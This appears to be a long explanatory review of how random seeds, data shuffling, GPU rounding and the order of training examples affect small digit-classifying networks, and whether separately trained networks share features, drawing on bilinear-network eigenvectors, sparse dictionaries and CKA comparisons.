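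Pham, Qian and colleagues explain in *Problems and Opportunities in Training Deep Learning Software Systems* how this affects training on a graphics processor, or GPU. A GPU does many calculations at once. When several of them add to the same total, their order isn't guaranteed, so the rounding varies between runs. Some software libraries also test several methods for the same operation and use the fastest, which may differ between runs. Some load images in parallel, which can change the order of the images even when the random seed is fixed.

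Heumos, Ehmele and colleagues (2021), in *mlf-core*, trained a small convolutional network on MNIST five times in each of several settings and compared the final losses. Fixing all the seeds did not make the losses identical on every type of hardware they tried, so they also had to force the library to use deterministic methods, which always add numbers in the same order. Two machines with the same hardware then produced exactly the same loss, but a machine with different hardware produced a different one.

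*Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications* (2024) describes 1,000 runs of a small network trained on a graph of citations, without random differences in the starting weights. After ten epochs, no two runs had the same weights.

Accuracy can vary too, at least on harder tasks. Pham and colleagues trained a large network on CIFAR-100, small photographs in 100 classes, 16 times with fixed seeds on the same GPU model. Overall accuracy ranged from 77.3% to 80.2%, and accuracy on photographs of camels ranged from 38.1% to 90.5%. They also trained LeNet5, an early convolutional network for digits, 16 times without fixing the seeds, and its accuracy ranged from 8.6% to 99.0%. Four runs stayed below 20%, so a bad combination of random choices can occasionally stop a digit network from learning.

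### How a rounding error grows

Training can amplify even a rounding error in the seventh digit. In *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, Summers and Dinneen (2021) trained a network on CIFAR-10 twice, changing only one starting weight by the smallest amount the computer can store (for example, from −0.0066514308 to −0.0066514313). The two networks' accuracies differed by 0.18 percentage points after one epoch and by more than 10 after three epochs, or about 300 steps. Both networks finished at about 90% accuracy.

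A difference of 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ needs only 31 doublings to exceed 1, and a hidden layer makes such growth possible. How fast a hidden unit's incoming weights change depends on its outgoing weights, and vice versa, so a difference in one soon causes a difference in the other. A linear classifier has no hidden layer, and its loss has a single valley. When Summers and Dinneen made the same tiny change in linear classifiers, no test prediction changed, but the instability appeared in networks with just one hidden layer.

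They also measured disagreement, the share of test images to which two networks give different answers. On CIFAR-10, varying one source of randomness at a time gave almost the same result each time:

| What differs between the runs | Disagreement |
|---|---|
| Starting weights | 10.7% |
| Shuffle | 10.6% |
| GPU calculations | 10.5% |
| One starting weight, by the smallest possible amount | 10.6% |
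| All ordinary sources together | 10.7% |

The effects don't add up, because once two networks have drifted apart, a second source of randomness can't separate them much further.

On MNIST the tiny change had a smaller effect. Summers and Dinneen used a convolutional network that got 99.14% of digits right. Pairs with different starting weights disagreed on 0.54% of the test images, or 54 digits, and pairs in which every source of randomness varied disagreed on 0.56%. Pairs that differed by the smallest possible change to one weight disagreed on 0.30%. They didn't publish a figure for the shuffle alone on MNIST, but it probably lies between 0.30% and 0.56%, since any change to the weights early in training should have at least as much effect as the smallest possible one.

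### Two shuffles from the same start

An example with one weight shows why shuffling the training examples matters. Suppose one batch has the loss (w − 1)², which pulls the weight towards 1, and another has the loss w², which pulls it towards 0. The weight starts at 0.5, and the learning rate is 0.1.

- With the first batch first, the weight goes to 0.6 and then to 0.48.
- With the second batch first, it goes to 0.4 and then to 0.52.

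The two results differ by 0.04. At a learning rate of 0.01 they differ by only 0.0004, because the difference is proportional to the square of the learning rate.

Frankle and colleagues tested how much the order of the training examples matters in whole networks. They made two copies of an untrained network, trained them with the examples shuffled differently, and measured the error barrier, which is the rise in error along the straight line between the two sets of trained weights. They counted the network as stable if the barrier was below 2 percentage points. For each type of network, they used three random starts and three pairs of shuffles per start.

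Their fully connected MNIST network, the same one they used for pruning, was stable. Its error rose by less than one percentage point along the line. In larger networks for photographs, error on the line rose to the level of random guessing, although the trained copies at both ends were accurate. (The copies of the larger networks also received different random alterations of the training images.)

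The larger networks became stable if the two copies shared the beginning of training. For ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, 2,000 shared steps, or 3% of the run, were enough. The network still got about 25% of test images wrong at that point, compared with 8.3% at the end, so most of what affects the barrier was settled well before the network had finished learning.

Fully connected digit networks with different starting weights usually need their units reordered before the barrier disappears, but the MNIST copies, which shared their starting weights, didn't. The simplest explanation is that the starting weights largely determine each unit's role, and reshuffling the training examples leaves most of those roles unchanged.

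This is indirect evidence, because Frankle and colleagues didn't compare the copies unit by unit, and a low barrier doesn't guarantee that the units match. *Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers* (Hepburn, Zielke and Raulf, 2025) reports fully connected networks with almost no barrier between them, although their weight vectors were nearly at right angles.

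A low barrier also doesn't mean that the copies give the same answers. In unpruned networks, Frankle and colleagues found no relation between the barrier and the number of images that two copies classified differently. Sharing the early part of training removed the barrier but hardly reduced that number.

### When the shuffle matters more

Altıntaş, Bachmann and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Linear Mode Connectivity*, repeated the shuffle test on MNIST with simpler networks to find out what creates a barrier. For networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, trained using gradient steps with momentum, which carry over part of the previous step, the barrier on test images was 0.05 percentage points. With Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight, the barrier was similar at a moderate learning rate but 2.86 points at a high one. Increasing the learning rate gradually to the high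 value over the first ten epochs reduced the barrier to 0.23 points.

Depth can also matter, even in networks without a squeezing function, where extra layers add nothing to what the network can compute. Two four-layer networks of this kind, trained with Adam from the same starting weights, had a barrier of 47.74 points between them at a high learning rate but only 0.07 at a moderate one. The shuffle can therefore lead to incompatible weights even when both networks compute simple functions.

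Altıntaş and colleagues also found that connecting each unit to only a small patch of the image didn't create a barrier, but requiring units at different positions to share weights, as in a convolutional network, made the barrier larger.

The size of the batches matters as well. Hepburn and colleagues use an approximate formula for the noise that batches add to training:

noise = η × (N/B − 1)

where η is the learning rate, N the number of training images and B the number in a batch. For 60,000 images, batches of 60 give 999η and batches of 600 give 99η. If a single batch contains every image, the noise is 0, and the shuffle can change only the order of addition. In their experiments, larger batches and lower learning rates did generally reduce the barrier.

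### Teaching some digits first

Shuffling the examples still mixes the digits. In a batch of 60, each digit appears about six times on average, and a particular digit has about a 0.2% chance of being missing. Training on the digits in groups is a much larger change, because thousands of steps can pass without any examples of half the digits.

In the one-weight example, 20 steps on the first batch followed by 20 on the second take the weight to about 0.01, while the reverse order takes it to about 0.99. If both runs then use the same batches in the same order, each step shrinks the difference between their weights by a fifth, and after 50 steps it is below 0.0001. But a network with hidden layers has many valleys, so the order of its early batches could have a lasting effect.

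Mutlu (2026), in *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence*, tested this on MNIST. Each experiment used two copies of a small convolutional network with the same starting weights:

1. One copy learned the digits 0–4 for ten epochs and then 5–9 for ten epochs. The other learned the two groups in the reverse sequence.
2. Both copies then trained on the same mixture of all ten digits, with the same batches in the same order.
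3. At fixed points in this shared phase, Mutlu compared their accuracy, their answers and their hidden layers.

A network that has just spent ten epochs on the digits 5–9 tends to forget 0–4, so without the shared phase the comparison would mostly show which group came last in training.

To compare the hidden layers, Mutlu used CKA, the score for how similarly two layers arrange the same images. The difference between two copies is

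difference = 1 − (CKA of the second convolutional layer + CKA of the 128-unit layer) / 2

so identical arrangements give 0. Two copies counted as matched at the first check where both had at least 97% accuracy and the gap between them was no more than 0.2 percentage points.

Of the 20 pairs, 16 matched within 10,000 steps. When they matched, their average difference was 0.139 (an average CKA of 0.861), and they disagreed on 3.06% of images. After 10,000 steps, the average difference across all 20 pairs was 0.153.

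Mutlu continued the shared phase to 50,000 steps with five pairs, more than ten times the roughly 4,700 steps of the two earlier phases combined. The difference was 0.153 after 10,000 steps, 0.163 after 25,000 and 0.190 after 50,000. It increased in four of the five pairs. Mutlu doesn't claim that it generally grows, because five pairs are too few to tell, but they do show that it wasn't fading.

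### Controls for the sequence experiment

The effect also occurs when both groups contain all ten digits. Mutlu tested this because missing digits might have explained the effect. While a network trains only on 0–4, every image pushes its outputs for 5–9 down. In the test, the digits were upright in one group and turned by 90 degrees in the other. All five pairs reached matching accuracy, and their average difference at that point was 0.162.

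Another possible cause is ReLU units that stop learning. If a unit's weighted sum is negative on every training image, its output and the gradients for its incoming weights are always 0. Training on one group of digits could switch off some units, and the shared phase might never switch them back on. LeakyReLU avoids this by multiplying negative sums by 0.01 instead of replacing them with 0, so a sum of −2 gives −0.02 and the unit can still learn.

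After 50,000 steps, the difference was 0.115 with LeakyReLU and 0.155 with ordinary ReLU units at the same learning rate. It was lower with LeakyReLU in all five pairs, and disagreement fell from 2.56% to 1.44%. This suggests that inactive units are part of the explanation, but the evidence is limited. One statistical test gave a p-value of 0.0625, the lowest it can give with five pairs, and the other gave 0.097.

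The learning rate is another reason for caution, because a small change in it seems to matter almost as much as changing the type of unit. Training with LeakyReLU broke down at the original rate of 0.05, so Mutlu repeated the comparison at 0.04. For ordinary ReLU units, the difference after 50,000 steps was 0.190 at a rate of 0.05 and 0.155 at 0.04.

Mutlu also tested whether the hidden layers still contained the same information about the digits by freezing each network after 10,000 steps and training a new linear classifier on the activations of its 128-unit layer. With 25 labelled images per digit, the networks that had learned 0–4 first were ahead by 1.0 percentage point on average. With 500 per digit, the gap was 0.09 points.

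The result with 500 images per digit isn't surprising, since each network's own output layer already classifies more than 98% of digits correctly from those 128 activations. The result with few images is more informative because it suggests that the order of the training examples affected how easily a new classifier could learn from the activations.

### What the sequence result lacks

Mutlu's paper is a recent single-author preprint about one small network and one set of images. The main experiment is fairly large for a network of this kind, and it controls for the starting weights and the whole shared phase. The control experiments provide weaker evidence because they have only five pairs each.

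The main problem is that Mutlu doesn't report a baseline, either for two copies that received all ten digits from the beginning in different shuffles or for two ordinary networks with different starting weights. Even a tiny change to one weight can grow during training, so almost any difference in the first 4,700 steps could make the copies' final difference greater than 0. We therefore can't tell how much of the 0.139 comes from teaching the digits in groups.

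In the closest available comparison, Yeom and Lee found a CKA of 0.9 to 1 between fully connected MNIST networks with different starts. That is a difference of 0 to 0.1 on Mutlu's scale, so 0.139 may be unusually large. But Yeom and Lee used a different type of network and different layers, and Mutlu averages each convolutional feature over all positions before calculating CKA, which also affects the score.

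The disagreement is easier to judge, because it can't exceed the two networks' error rates added together.

| Pairs of MNIST networks | Disagreement | Highest possible | Share of highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different starting weights (Summers and Dinneen) | 0.54% | 1.72% | 31% |
| Tiny change to one weight (Summers and Dinneen) | 0.30% | 1.72% | 17% |
| Opposite sequences, after 10,000 shared steps (Mutlu) | 2.74% | 2.91% | 94% |
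| Upright and turned digits, after 10,000 shared steps (Mutlu) | 2.44% | 2.57% | 95% |

A share of 94% is unusually high. It means the copies, which made about 140 and 152 errors on the 10,000 test images, had at most 17 errors in common on average. Ordinary networks tend to share more errors because some handwritten digits are hard for any network to read. One explanation is that each copy remains worse at a different group of digits, but Mutlu doesn't break down the errors by digit. The disagreement and accuracy figures may also come from different sets of test images, in which case the limit of 17 doesn't apply.

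### How the shuffle and sequence results fit together

Frankle and colleagues found that a digit network reaches nearly the same solution however its training examples are shuffled, while Mutlu found that early training has a lasting effect on the network. These results are compatible because the experiments differ in three ways.

When two runs shuffle their examples, both see the same mixture of digits in every epoch, so many of the small differences between batches cancel out. Runs that see the examples in opposite sequences instead spend thousands of steps learning different things.

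The two experiments also used different kinds of network. Frankle and colleagues' was fully connected and Mutlu's was convolutional, and sharing weights across positions makes networks more sensitive to the shuffle. Hepburn and colleagues trained two copies of a network at the same time on separate halves of the data. One half had 20% of the images of 0–4 and 80% of those of 5–9, and the other had the rest. Under training conditions chosen to keep the copies stable when the halves were balanced, fully connected networks remained linearly connected, while ResNets did not. A fully connected network might therefore be less affected by Mutlu's sequences, although both of Hepburn and colleagues' halves contained every digit.

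Finally, the two experiments use different measures. Frankle and colleagues don't report CKA for their MNIST copies, and Mutlu doesn't report a barrier. Two copies could have a barrier below one percentage point and a CKA of 0.86, and still give dozens of different answers.

### Which source matters more

In an ordinary digit network, what each unit does probably depends more on the starting weights than on the order of the training examples. Fully connected networks that start with the same weights can be averaged without reordering their units, while those that start with different weights usually can't. This conclusion is less certain for convolutional networks and for training with high learning rates.

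The starting weights and the shuffle probably affect the network's answers about equally. They did on CIFAR-10, and on MNIST, different starting weights alone caused almost as much disagreement between runs as all sources of variation together. Even rounding errors may cause more than half as much. Teaching the digits in groups, which isn't part of ordinary training, could have a larger effect than any of these, but whether it does is unknown.

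None of these studies varies the starting weights, the shuffle, the sequence and the order of addition separately in one digit network and compares the results on the same measures. The most useful next experiment would be to train two copies of a network from the same starting weights with different shuffles, pair their units by their activations, and count how many units are paired with the unit in the same position in the other copy. In a layer of 100 units, chance alone would produce about one such pair. A count close to 100 would confirm that the starting weights determine which role each unit takes.

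## Whether separately trained networks share features beneath their units

A digit network's starting weights seem to determine which unit takes which role, so a new seed changes the roles. The set of roles could still be the same in every run. Universality is the claim that separately trained networks learn the same features, and it comes in three strengths:

- In the strong form, the networks have the same units. If one has a unit for a loop at the top, so does the other, under a different number.
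- In the middle form, the networks have the same features but spread them differently over their units. One may have a unit for the loop, while in the other the loop corresponds to a weighted sum of twelve activations.
- In the weak form, the networks only arrange the inputs similarly. Both might place 4s near 9s and far from 0s, whatever features they use.

The high CKA scores between MNIST networks support the weak form. The middle form is harder to test because it requires a definition of a feature. If two layers span the same space, every direction in one has an exact counterpart in the other, including many that nobody would call features. A test needs a rule for picking a few directions in each network separately. If the rule picks matching directions in both, the networks share more than the space their layers span.

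### Why features might agree, and why they might not

Maiorca (2026), in *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds*, gives the main reason to expect separately trained networks to share features. They receive the same data, minimise the same loss and have to make the same distinctions, even though their starting weights and paths through training can differ. If a property of the ink helps one network separate 4s from 9s, it should help another too.

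Maiorca compares networks by describing each input by the angles between its activations and those of a few reference inputs. Suppose an image has activations (1, 0) in network A and a reference image has (0.6, 0.8). The cosine of the angle between them is 0.6. If network B's activations are A's rotated by 90 degrees, they are (0, 1) and (−0.8, 0.6), and the cosine is still 0.6. When networks use these descriptions, part of one can work with part of another without retraining. This supports only the weak form, because the angles don't depend on which directions count as features.

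In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) list five signs that such a theory is emerging. One is that different networks share behaviour, including representations. They expect the theory to describe mainly coarse averages and to fail in many small or hand-made cases. A digit network with 16 units per layer could easily be such a case.

Universality may not hold, because the training pressure that networks share acts only on their outputs. In the loop-and-stem example, it doesn't favour units for l and s over units for l + s and l − s. An easy task also constrains a network's features less than a hard one, and MNIST is easy enough that a wide network can still read digits when a later layer is left at its random starting weights.

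So the disagreement is largely about whether anything besides the loss on the training images makes a network more likely to learn one code than another. Weight decay, noise, sparsity and the type of unit could each have this effect.

### A digit network made of products

The most direct test on digits comes from Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*. (An MLP, or multi-layer perceptron, is a fully connected network.) Their hidden units have no squeezing function. Each unit has two lists of incoming weights, w and v, and multiplies the two weighted sums:

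h = (w · x)(v · x)

This makes it possible to rewrite each output in terms of patterns in the input:

1. Multiplying out the brackets turns h into the sum of wᵢvⱼxᵢxⱼ over all pairs of pixels i and j. In matrix notation this is xᵀ(wvᵀ)x, where wvᵀ is a table with wᵢvⱼ in row i and column j.
2. The output for a digit is a weighted sum of the units' activations. If the outgoing weights are u₁, u₂ and so on, the output is xᵀQx, with Q = u₁w₁v₁ᵀ + u₂w₂v₂ᵀ + …
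3. Every pair of different pixels occurs twice in this sum, once as xᵢxⱼ and once as xⱼxᵢ. Replacing the two entries of Q by their average makes Q symmetric and leaves the output unchanged.
4. A symmetric matrix has eigenvectors e₁, e₂ and so on, which are lists of length 1 at right angles to one another. Multiplying Q by an eigenvector only rescales it, by a number λ called the eigenvalue. Q is then the sum of the tables λeeᵀ, and the output becomes

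output = λ₁(e₁ · x)² + λ₂(e₂ · x)² + …

An eigenvector has one number per pixel, so it can be displayed as a 28 by 28 picture. An image that overlaps strongly with this pattern raises the output if λ is positive and lowers it if λ is negative. The overlap is squared, so reversing the pattern's signs doesn't change its effect. Ink only on the positive areas or only on the negative areas gives a large result, but ink on both cancels out.

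Two small networks with two pixels each show why this is useful for comparing runs.

| | First weights, w | Second weights, v | Outgoing weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network A, only unit | (1, 1) | (1, −1) | 1 |
| Network B, unit 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 |
| Network B, unit 2 | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | −1 |

Both networks compute x₁² − x₂². In network A, the table wvᵀ has the rows (1, −1) and (1, −1). Averaging the off-diagonal entries, −1 and 1, gives 0, so Q has the rows (1, 0) and (0, −1), the same as in network B. The eigenvectors of Q are (1, 0), with eigenvalue 1, and (0, 1), with eigenvalue −1. The two networks therefore have the same patterns, although their units differ in kind and number.

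Eigenvectors therefore provide the rule needed for the middle form. However, they describe how the output depends on the image, not how the computation is divided among the hidden units, so two runs with the same eigenvectors can still have completely different hidden units.

In the real network, an embedding layer first turns the pixels into a list of weighted sums and passes it to the product units. Pearce and colleagues use the embedding weights to convert the eigenvectors back into pictures. Rotating the embedding would not change these pictures but stretching it could, so the pictures are not entirely independent of the wiring.

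### Strokes, whole digits and input noise

Each digit has 512 eigenvectors in the network that Pearce and colleagues examine most closely, but only a small fraction have eigenvalues far from zero. In an earlier paper, *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024), Pearce, Dooms and Rigg kept only ten eigenvectors per digit, and accuracy fell by less than 1%.

The top positive pattern for a digit usually shows a curve segment or the whole digit. For the 5, the first two positive patterns pick out the horizontal stroke at the top, at slightly different heights, and the next two pick out the bottom segment. The second pattern for the 6 matches the whole digit. Negative patterns tend to show ink that would turn the digit into another one. For example, an image containing the strokes in the first negative pattern for the 4 would most likely be a 9.

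A pattern can look obvious and still have a surprising role. In the earlier paper, the three images that most strongly activated the top positive pattern for the digit 1 were all 4s. The top negative pattern responds to horizontal lines in the middle of the image, and Pearce and colleagues expect it to cancel the effect of the 4s on the positive pattern. Someone who looked only at the positive pattern would expect the network to confuse 1s and 4s more often than it does.

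Pearce and colleagues also tried the method on a task with a known answer. The network had to answer yes if an image resembled a particular image of a 1 or the same image with black and white swapped. Training a product network on this task consistently gave one large positive eigenvalue, whose eigenvector matched the target. This is good evidence that eigenvectors can reveal a rule the network uses, at least when the rule is itself a squared similarity.

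The training method greatly changed the pictures. Without added noise, the patterns concentrated on pixels near the edge that are rarely bright. With more noise on the input, they looked more like digits. This fits the earlier point that noise pushes training to shrink weights on pixels that are normally black. In the first paper, adding noise to the inputs of every layer also raised accuracy from 98.05% to 98.34%.

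The effect of noise on the number of patterns is less clear. Pearce and colleagues write in their main discussion that noise leaves fewer important eigenvectors, but in their appendix they measured more. Weight decay reduces the number. Dropout had little effect on the patterns, even at rates above 0.5. This doesn't contradict the strokes that Hinton and colleagues found with dropout, because those were in pictures of single units from a different kind of network.

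### How closely the patterns agree

Across five runs, the top patterns for the same digit had an average cosine similarity between 0.8 and 0.9, depending on network size. The order of the leading patterns was also very consistent. Agreement between runs was generally higher for larger networks.

Two random lists of 784 numbers typically have a cosine of about 0.04, so chance can't explain the result. But the patterns are far from identical. At a cosine of 0.85, they are 32 degrees apart, and one accounts for 72% of the squared length of the other.

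A stricter baseline would compare two pictures that resemble the same digit for some other reason, such as blurred averages of two different sets of 3s. These would also have a high cosine similarity, and Pearce and colleagues don't report such a comparison. The templates of a classifier with no hidden layer would also be a useful baseline, because they should agree closely between runs even though the classifier has no hidden features.

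Cosines can also understate how similar two networks are, because small differences between runs can mix two patterns that are almost equally important. If Q has the rows (1, 0) and (0, 0.98), its top eigenvector is (1, 0). Changing both zeros to 0.02 turns that eigenvector by 32 degrees, although the outputs hardly change. If the second eigenvalue were 0.5 instead of 0.98, the same change would turn it by only about 2 degrees.

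The earlier paper partly avoids the problem of order by searching for the best match to each pattern. Between networks of the same size, the best matches had a cosine similarity of about 0.9 for roughly the top five patterns per digit. Between a network with an embedding of 300 numbers and one with an embedding of 30, the similarity fell to between 0.5 and 0.6, though some of those pairs still looked alike.

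One possible reason for such good agreement is that a product network is a linear classifier of pixel pairs. Each output is a weighted sum of the 307,720 different products of two pixels, counting each pixel multiplied by itself. For the usual losses, a linear classifier's loss surface has a single valley, although the bottom can be flat where the training images leave some weights undetermined. Noise and weight decay help determine where on the flat bottom training ends.

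Training doesn't adjust the entries of Q directly, and a narrow layer can't produce every Q, so different runs can still end with different Qs. The limit on which Qs a layer can produce matters less in wider networks, which fits the better agreement Pearce and colleagues found there. If this explanation is right, much of the agreement comes from choosing a type of network in which different codes can add up to the same Q.

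### From products to ReLU units

An ordinary ReLU network has no fixed Q. A layer of 16 ReLU units has up to 65,536 combinations of active and inactive units, and each combination gives a different linear formula for the outputs. The single-valley argument also fails, because the outputs are not weighted sums of one fixed set of pixel products.

Pearce and colleagues don't compare eigenvectors across runs of ReLU networks. They say their method doesn't work on the original network from the task with the known answer, so they had to train a product network on that task instead. Their results therefore show that one kind of digit network can learn consistent patterns, but they don't show that Sanderson's or Nielsen's network does.

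They did convert a language model with 1.1 billion weights into a version with product units. Its original units already multiplied one weighted sum by a squeezed version of another, so further training could gradually remove the squeezing. After 400 million tokens (words or parts of words), the loss was about 0.05 higher than in a copy that had the same amount of extra training without the conversion. A plain ReLU unit has only one weighted sum, so the method doesn't apply directly to ReLU networks. Even where the method does apply, the patterns describe the converted network, which may differ from the original.

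Extra layers also make the patterns harder to use. In a two-layer product network, every second-layer eigenvector has its own set of first-layer eigenvectors, so 300 of each gives 90,000 patterns per digit. In the earlier paper, the leading patterns for a 6 in such a network included both sharp lines that counted for a 6 and vague 6-like shapes that counted against it. Pearce and colleagues suggest that the vague shapes help the network reject images that only roughly resemble a 6.

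One possible test for ReLU networks is to train several with different seeds, then train a separate product network to reproduce the outputs of each. If the product networks do this accurately on noisy and altered digits as well as normal ones, differences between their eigenvectors would suggest that the ReLU networks also differ. Similar eigenvectors would be harder to interpret, because product networks tend to have similar eigenvectors anyway.

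The evidence on ReLU digit networks is indirect so far. Wide networks can be averaged after their units are reordered, and their later layers arrange the test images similarly. These findings are compatible with shared features but don't establish them.

### Fitting a dictionary to the same network twice

A sparse dictionary is another way to pick out features without relying on single units. It describes a layer's activations on an input x as a sum of a few directions from a long list:

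activations ≈ z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + zₘaₘ

The directions a₁ to aₘ are the dictionary. The amounts z can't be negative, and at most k of them are above zero on any one input. Researchers usually find the dictionary by training a second, small network called a sparse autoencoder, which has its own random starting weights.

Sparsity could favour one code even where the loss does not. In the loop-and-stem example, describing a 9, a 0 and a 1 takes four non-zero values with l and s, but five with l + s and l − s. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) proves a more general result. Suppose that a network's activations are sparse sums of a fixed set of features, and that the inputs include a sufficiently rich range of combinations. Then only one well-behaved dictionary of that size and sparsity describes the activations exactly, apart from the numbering of its features.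 Any smaller dictionary needs at least twice as many features on some inputs.

Their example is a person who often sees a tree beside a sidewalk. A single word for the combination would save space, but describing a tree on its own would then take that word plus another meaning "no sidewalk". Separate words for tree and sidewalk are more efficient when the person has to describe them both together and alone.

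The theorem explains why features would be universal if such features exist, but it doesn't prove that they exist. Peng and colleagues acknowledge this, and note that dictionaries fitted with different seeds often contain different features. They measured how much the dictionaries differ using a large model that turns each text into a list of 3,072 numbers. They fitted two dictionaries of each size, paired their directions one to one, and counted the pairs with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

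| Directions in each dictionary | Most active at once, k | Directions with a match |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 470 (91.8%) |
| 4,096 | 32 | 3,564 (87.0%) |
| 32,768 | 64 | 17,856 (54.5%) |

The text model was the same throughout and only the dictionary had a new seed, so the table measures the stability of the tool, not how two trained networks differ. The last row is therefore not evidence that almost half of a network's features change with the seed. The value of k also doubled in that row, so the size of the dictionary may not be the only cause of the fall.

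Two separately fitted dictionaries of 32,768 directions might match on only about half their directions, even if they were fitted to identical networks. A 50% match rate between two networks could therefore come from the dictionary fitting alone, while the same rate with 512 directions would suggest that the networks differ.

Peng and colleagues also compared dictionaries from two different text models, each with 131,072 features. They found about 11,000 pairs whose activations had a correlation of at least 0.7, or 8% of each dictionary. At a threshold of 0.5, they found about 27,000. Some shared features were quite specific, such as mechanical bearings and comments in computer code. The low percentage doesn't show that the other features are absent from one model, since there is no test with different seeds at this size.

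Features that were more common in the texts were more likely to appear in larger dictionaries too. About 70% of the directions in dictionaries of 4,096 had a match in every larger dictionary. This agrees with the theory, which predicts that a limited dictionary will recover the most common features first. A rare feature may therefore be real but missing from many fits.

Separately trained language models also agree most in their predictions of common tokens. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) compared five seeds for each of several model sizes. Predictions of frequent tokens and of function words such as "the" became similar across seeds. On rare tokens, the models ended training further apart than they had started. During one phase of training, every model's predictions improved while the models grew less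 alike, so better performance doesn't guarantee convergence.

### More tasks, fewer differences

The multitask scaling hypothesis is that fewer representations can support many tasks than can support a few. If an easy task permits many representations, adding tasks should therefore rule some of them out. Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, tested the hypothesis with small language models that answered questions about 5,075 real cities.

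The models received a code for each city but not its coordinates. There were seven tasks, including calculating the distance between two cities and the angle formed by three. Park trained models from different random starts on one, two or three of these tasks, then compared their hidden layers using CKA.

Models trained on a single task varied considerably, even when only the seed differed. When models were trained on more tasks, the average CKA rose to about 0.85 in the later layers and the variation between seeds fell. The average included only pairs of models with no task in common, so learning the same task does not explain the similarity. Nearly all the single-task models reached high accuracy on their own task, so poor learning probably did not cause their differences.

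If a network's only task is to count the total number of loops (l) and stems (s) in a digit, a layer needs to carry only l + s. If the network must also detect whether there is a loop, the layer needs enough information to recover both l and s. Networks can still store this information either as l and s or as l + s and l − s. Training on more tasks can therefore make networks' arrangements of inputs more alike without giving them the same units.

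Park's experiment used maps and transformers, so its numbers don't apply to fully connected digit networks. A version for MNIST could train a network to predict the slant and thickness of the writing as well as the digit. If the hypothesis is right, networks trained from different seeds would then differ less, especially in how they arrange images of the same digit.

Park took the model trained on all seven tasks and trained it further on questions about 100 invented cities in the Atlantic. Learning the cities through the angle task helped with all the other tasks, but learning them through the distance task helped with none. Although the model's internal layout looked like a world map, the model could not always use new places in other tasks where the map was relevant.

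### Fractured and entangled representations

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar et al., 2025) gives a reason to expect a gap like this. The paper challenges "representational optimism", the belief that networks develop better internal representations as they grow. It hypothesizes instead that ordinary training tends to produce representations that are fractured, with what should be one function split into redundant pieces, and entangled, with functions that should be independent affecting one another.

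In a digit network, a fractured representation might have one unit for the loop of a 9 and another for the top loop of an 8, although a single unit could detect both. The representation would be entangled if changing the unit for the 9's loop also affected how the network handled slanted 7s. Neither fault necessarily reduces accuracy on normal digits.

*Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) makes the related point that two representations can agree on all observed data and still differ when someone intervenes. Suppose network A has one loop unit that contributes to both 8s and 9s, while network B has a separate loop unit for each. The two networks could give the same outputs on the test images, but removing A's loop unit would impair recognition of both digits, while removing one of B's would impair recognition of only one.

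This is a serious problem for the evidence for universality, most of which comes from comparing networks on ordinary inputs. CKA could be high whether or not the representations are fractured. The eigenvectors of a product network don't show whether they are fractured either, because Q adds up the contributions of all the units. If one unit handles a stroke in one network and ten redundant units handle it in another, the two networks can give exactly the same pattern.

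Kumar and colleagues hypothesise that networks tend to develop fractured and entangled representations, though some digit networks may be better organised. The clear patterns in noise-trained product networks show that the relation between image and output can be quite orderly. The hidden layer can still be disorderly, so researchers have to test it separately.

### What a finding about one network says about the next

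How far a finding carries over depends on what produces it. Some results follow from the data or the training method, while others depend on the wiring of one run. For two digit networks that differ only in their seeds, the evidence supports the following expectations:

| Finding in the first network | What to expect in the second |
|---|---|
| Without weight decay, weights on always-black pixels keep their random starting values | The same, because no training image can change them |
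| The last hidden layer places most 4s closer to 9s than to 0s | Probably the same, given the high CKA between runs |
| Ink along the top raises the output for 5 | Probably the same in a product network trained with noise, but untested across ReLU networks |
| Some unit responds to a loop at the top | Uncertain, since the loop may correspond to a combination of units |
| Unit 7 responds to that loop | Probably a different unit, if there is one |
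| Removing one unit causes errors mainly on 4s | Needs a new test, because another network may divide the work differently |
| A noise image is classified as a 5 | Needs a new test, because unfamiliar images can expose differences that normal digits hide |

Digit networks train in minutes, so checking a finding on several seeds is quick. But five successes in five runs don't establish that a finding holds in nearly all runs. A finding that held in only 55% of all possible runs would still appear in five out of five about 5% of the time. Ruling out rates below 95% with the same confidence takes 59 successes in a row.

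The check should also include a control for variation in the dictionary fitting. Before comparing dictionaries from two networks, a researcher can fit two dictionaries to the first network with different seeds and count the matches. If 55% match within one network and 50% between networks, most of the apparent difference comes from the fitting. If the figures are 92% and 50%, the networks themselves probably differ.
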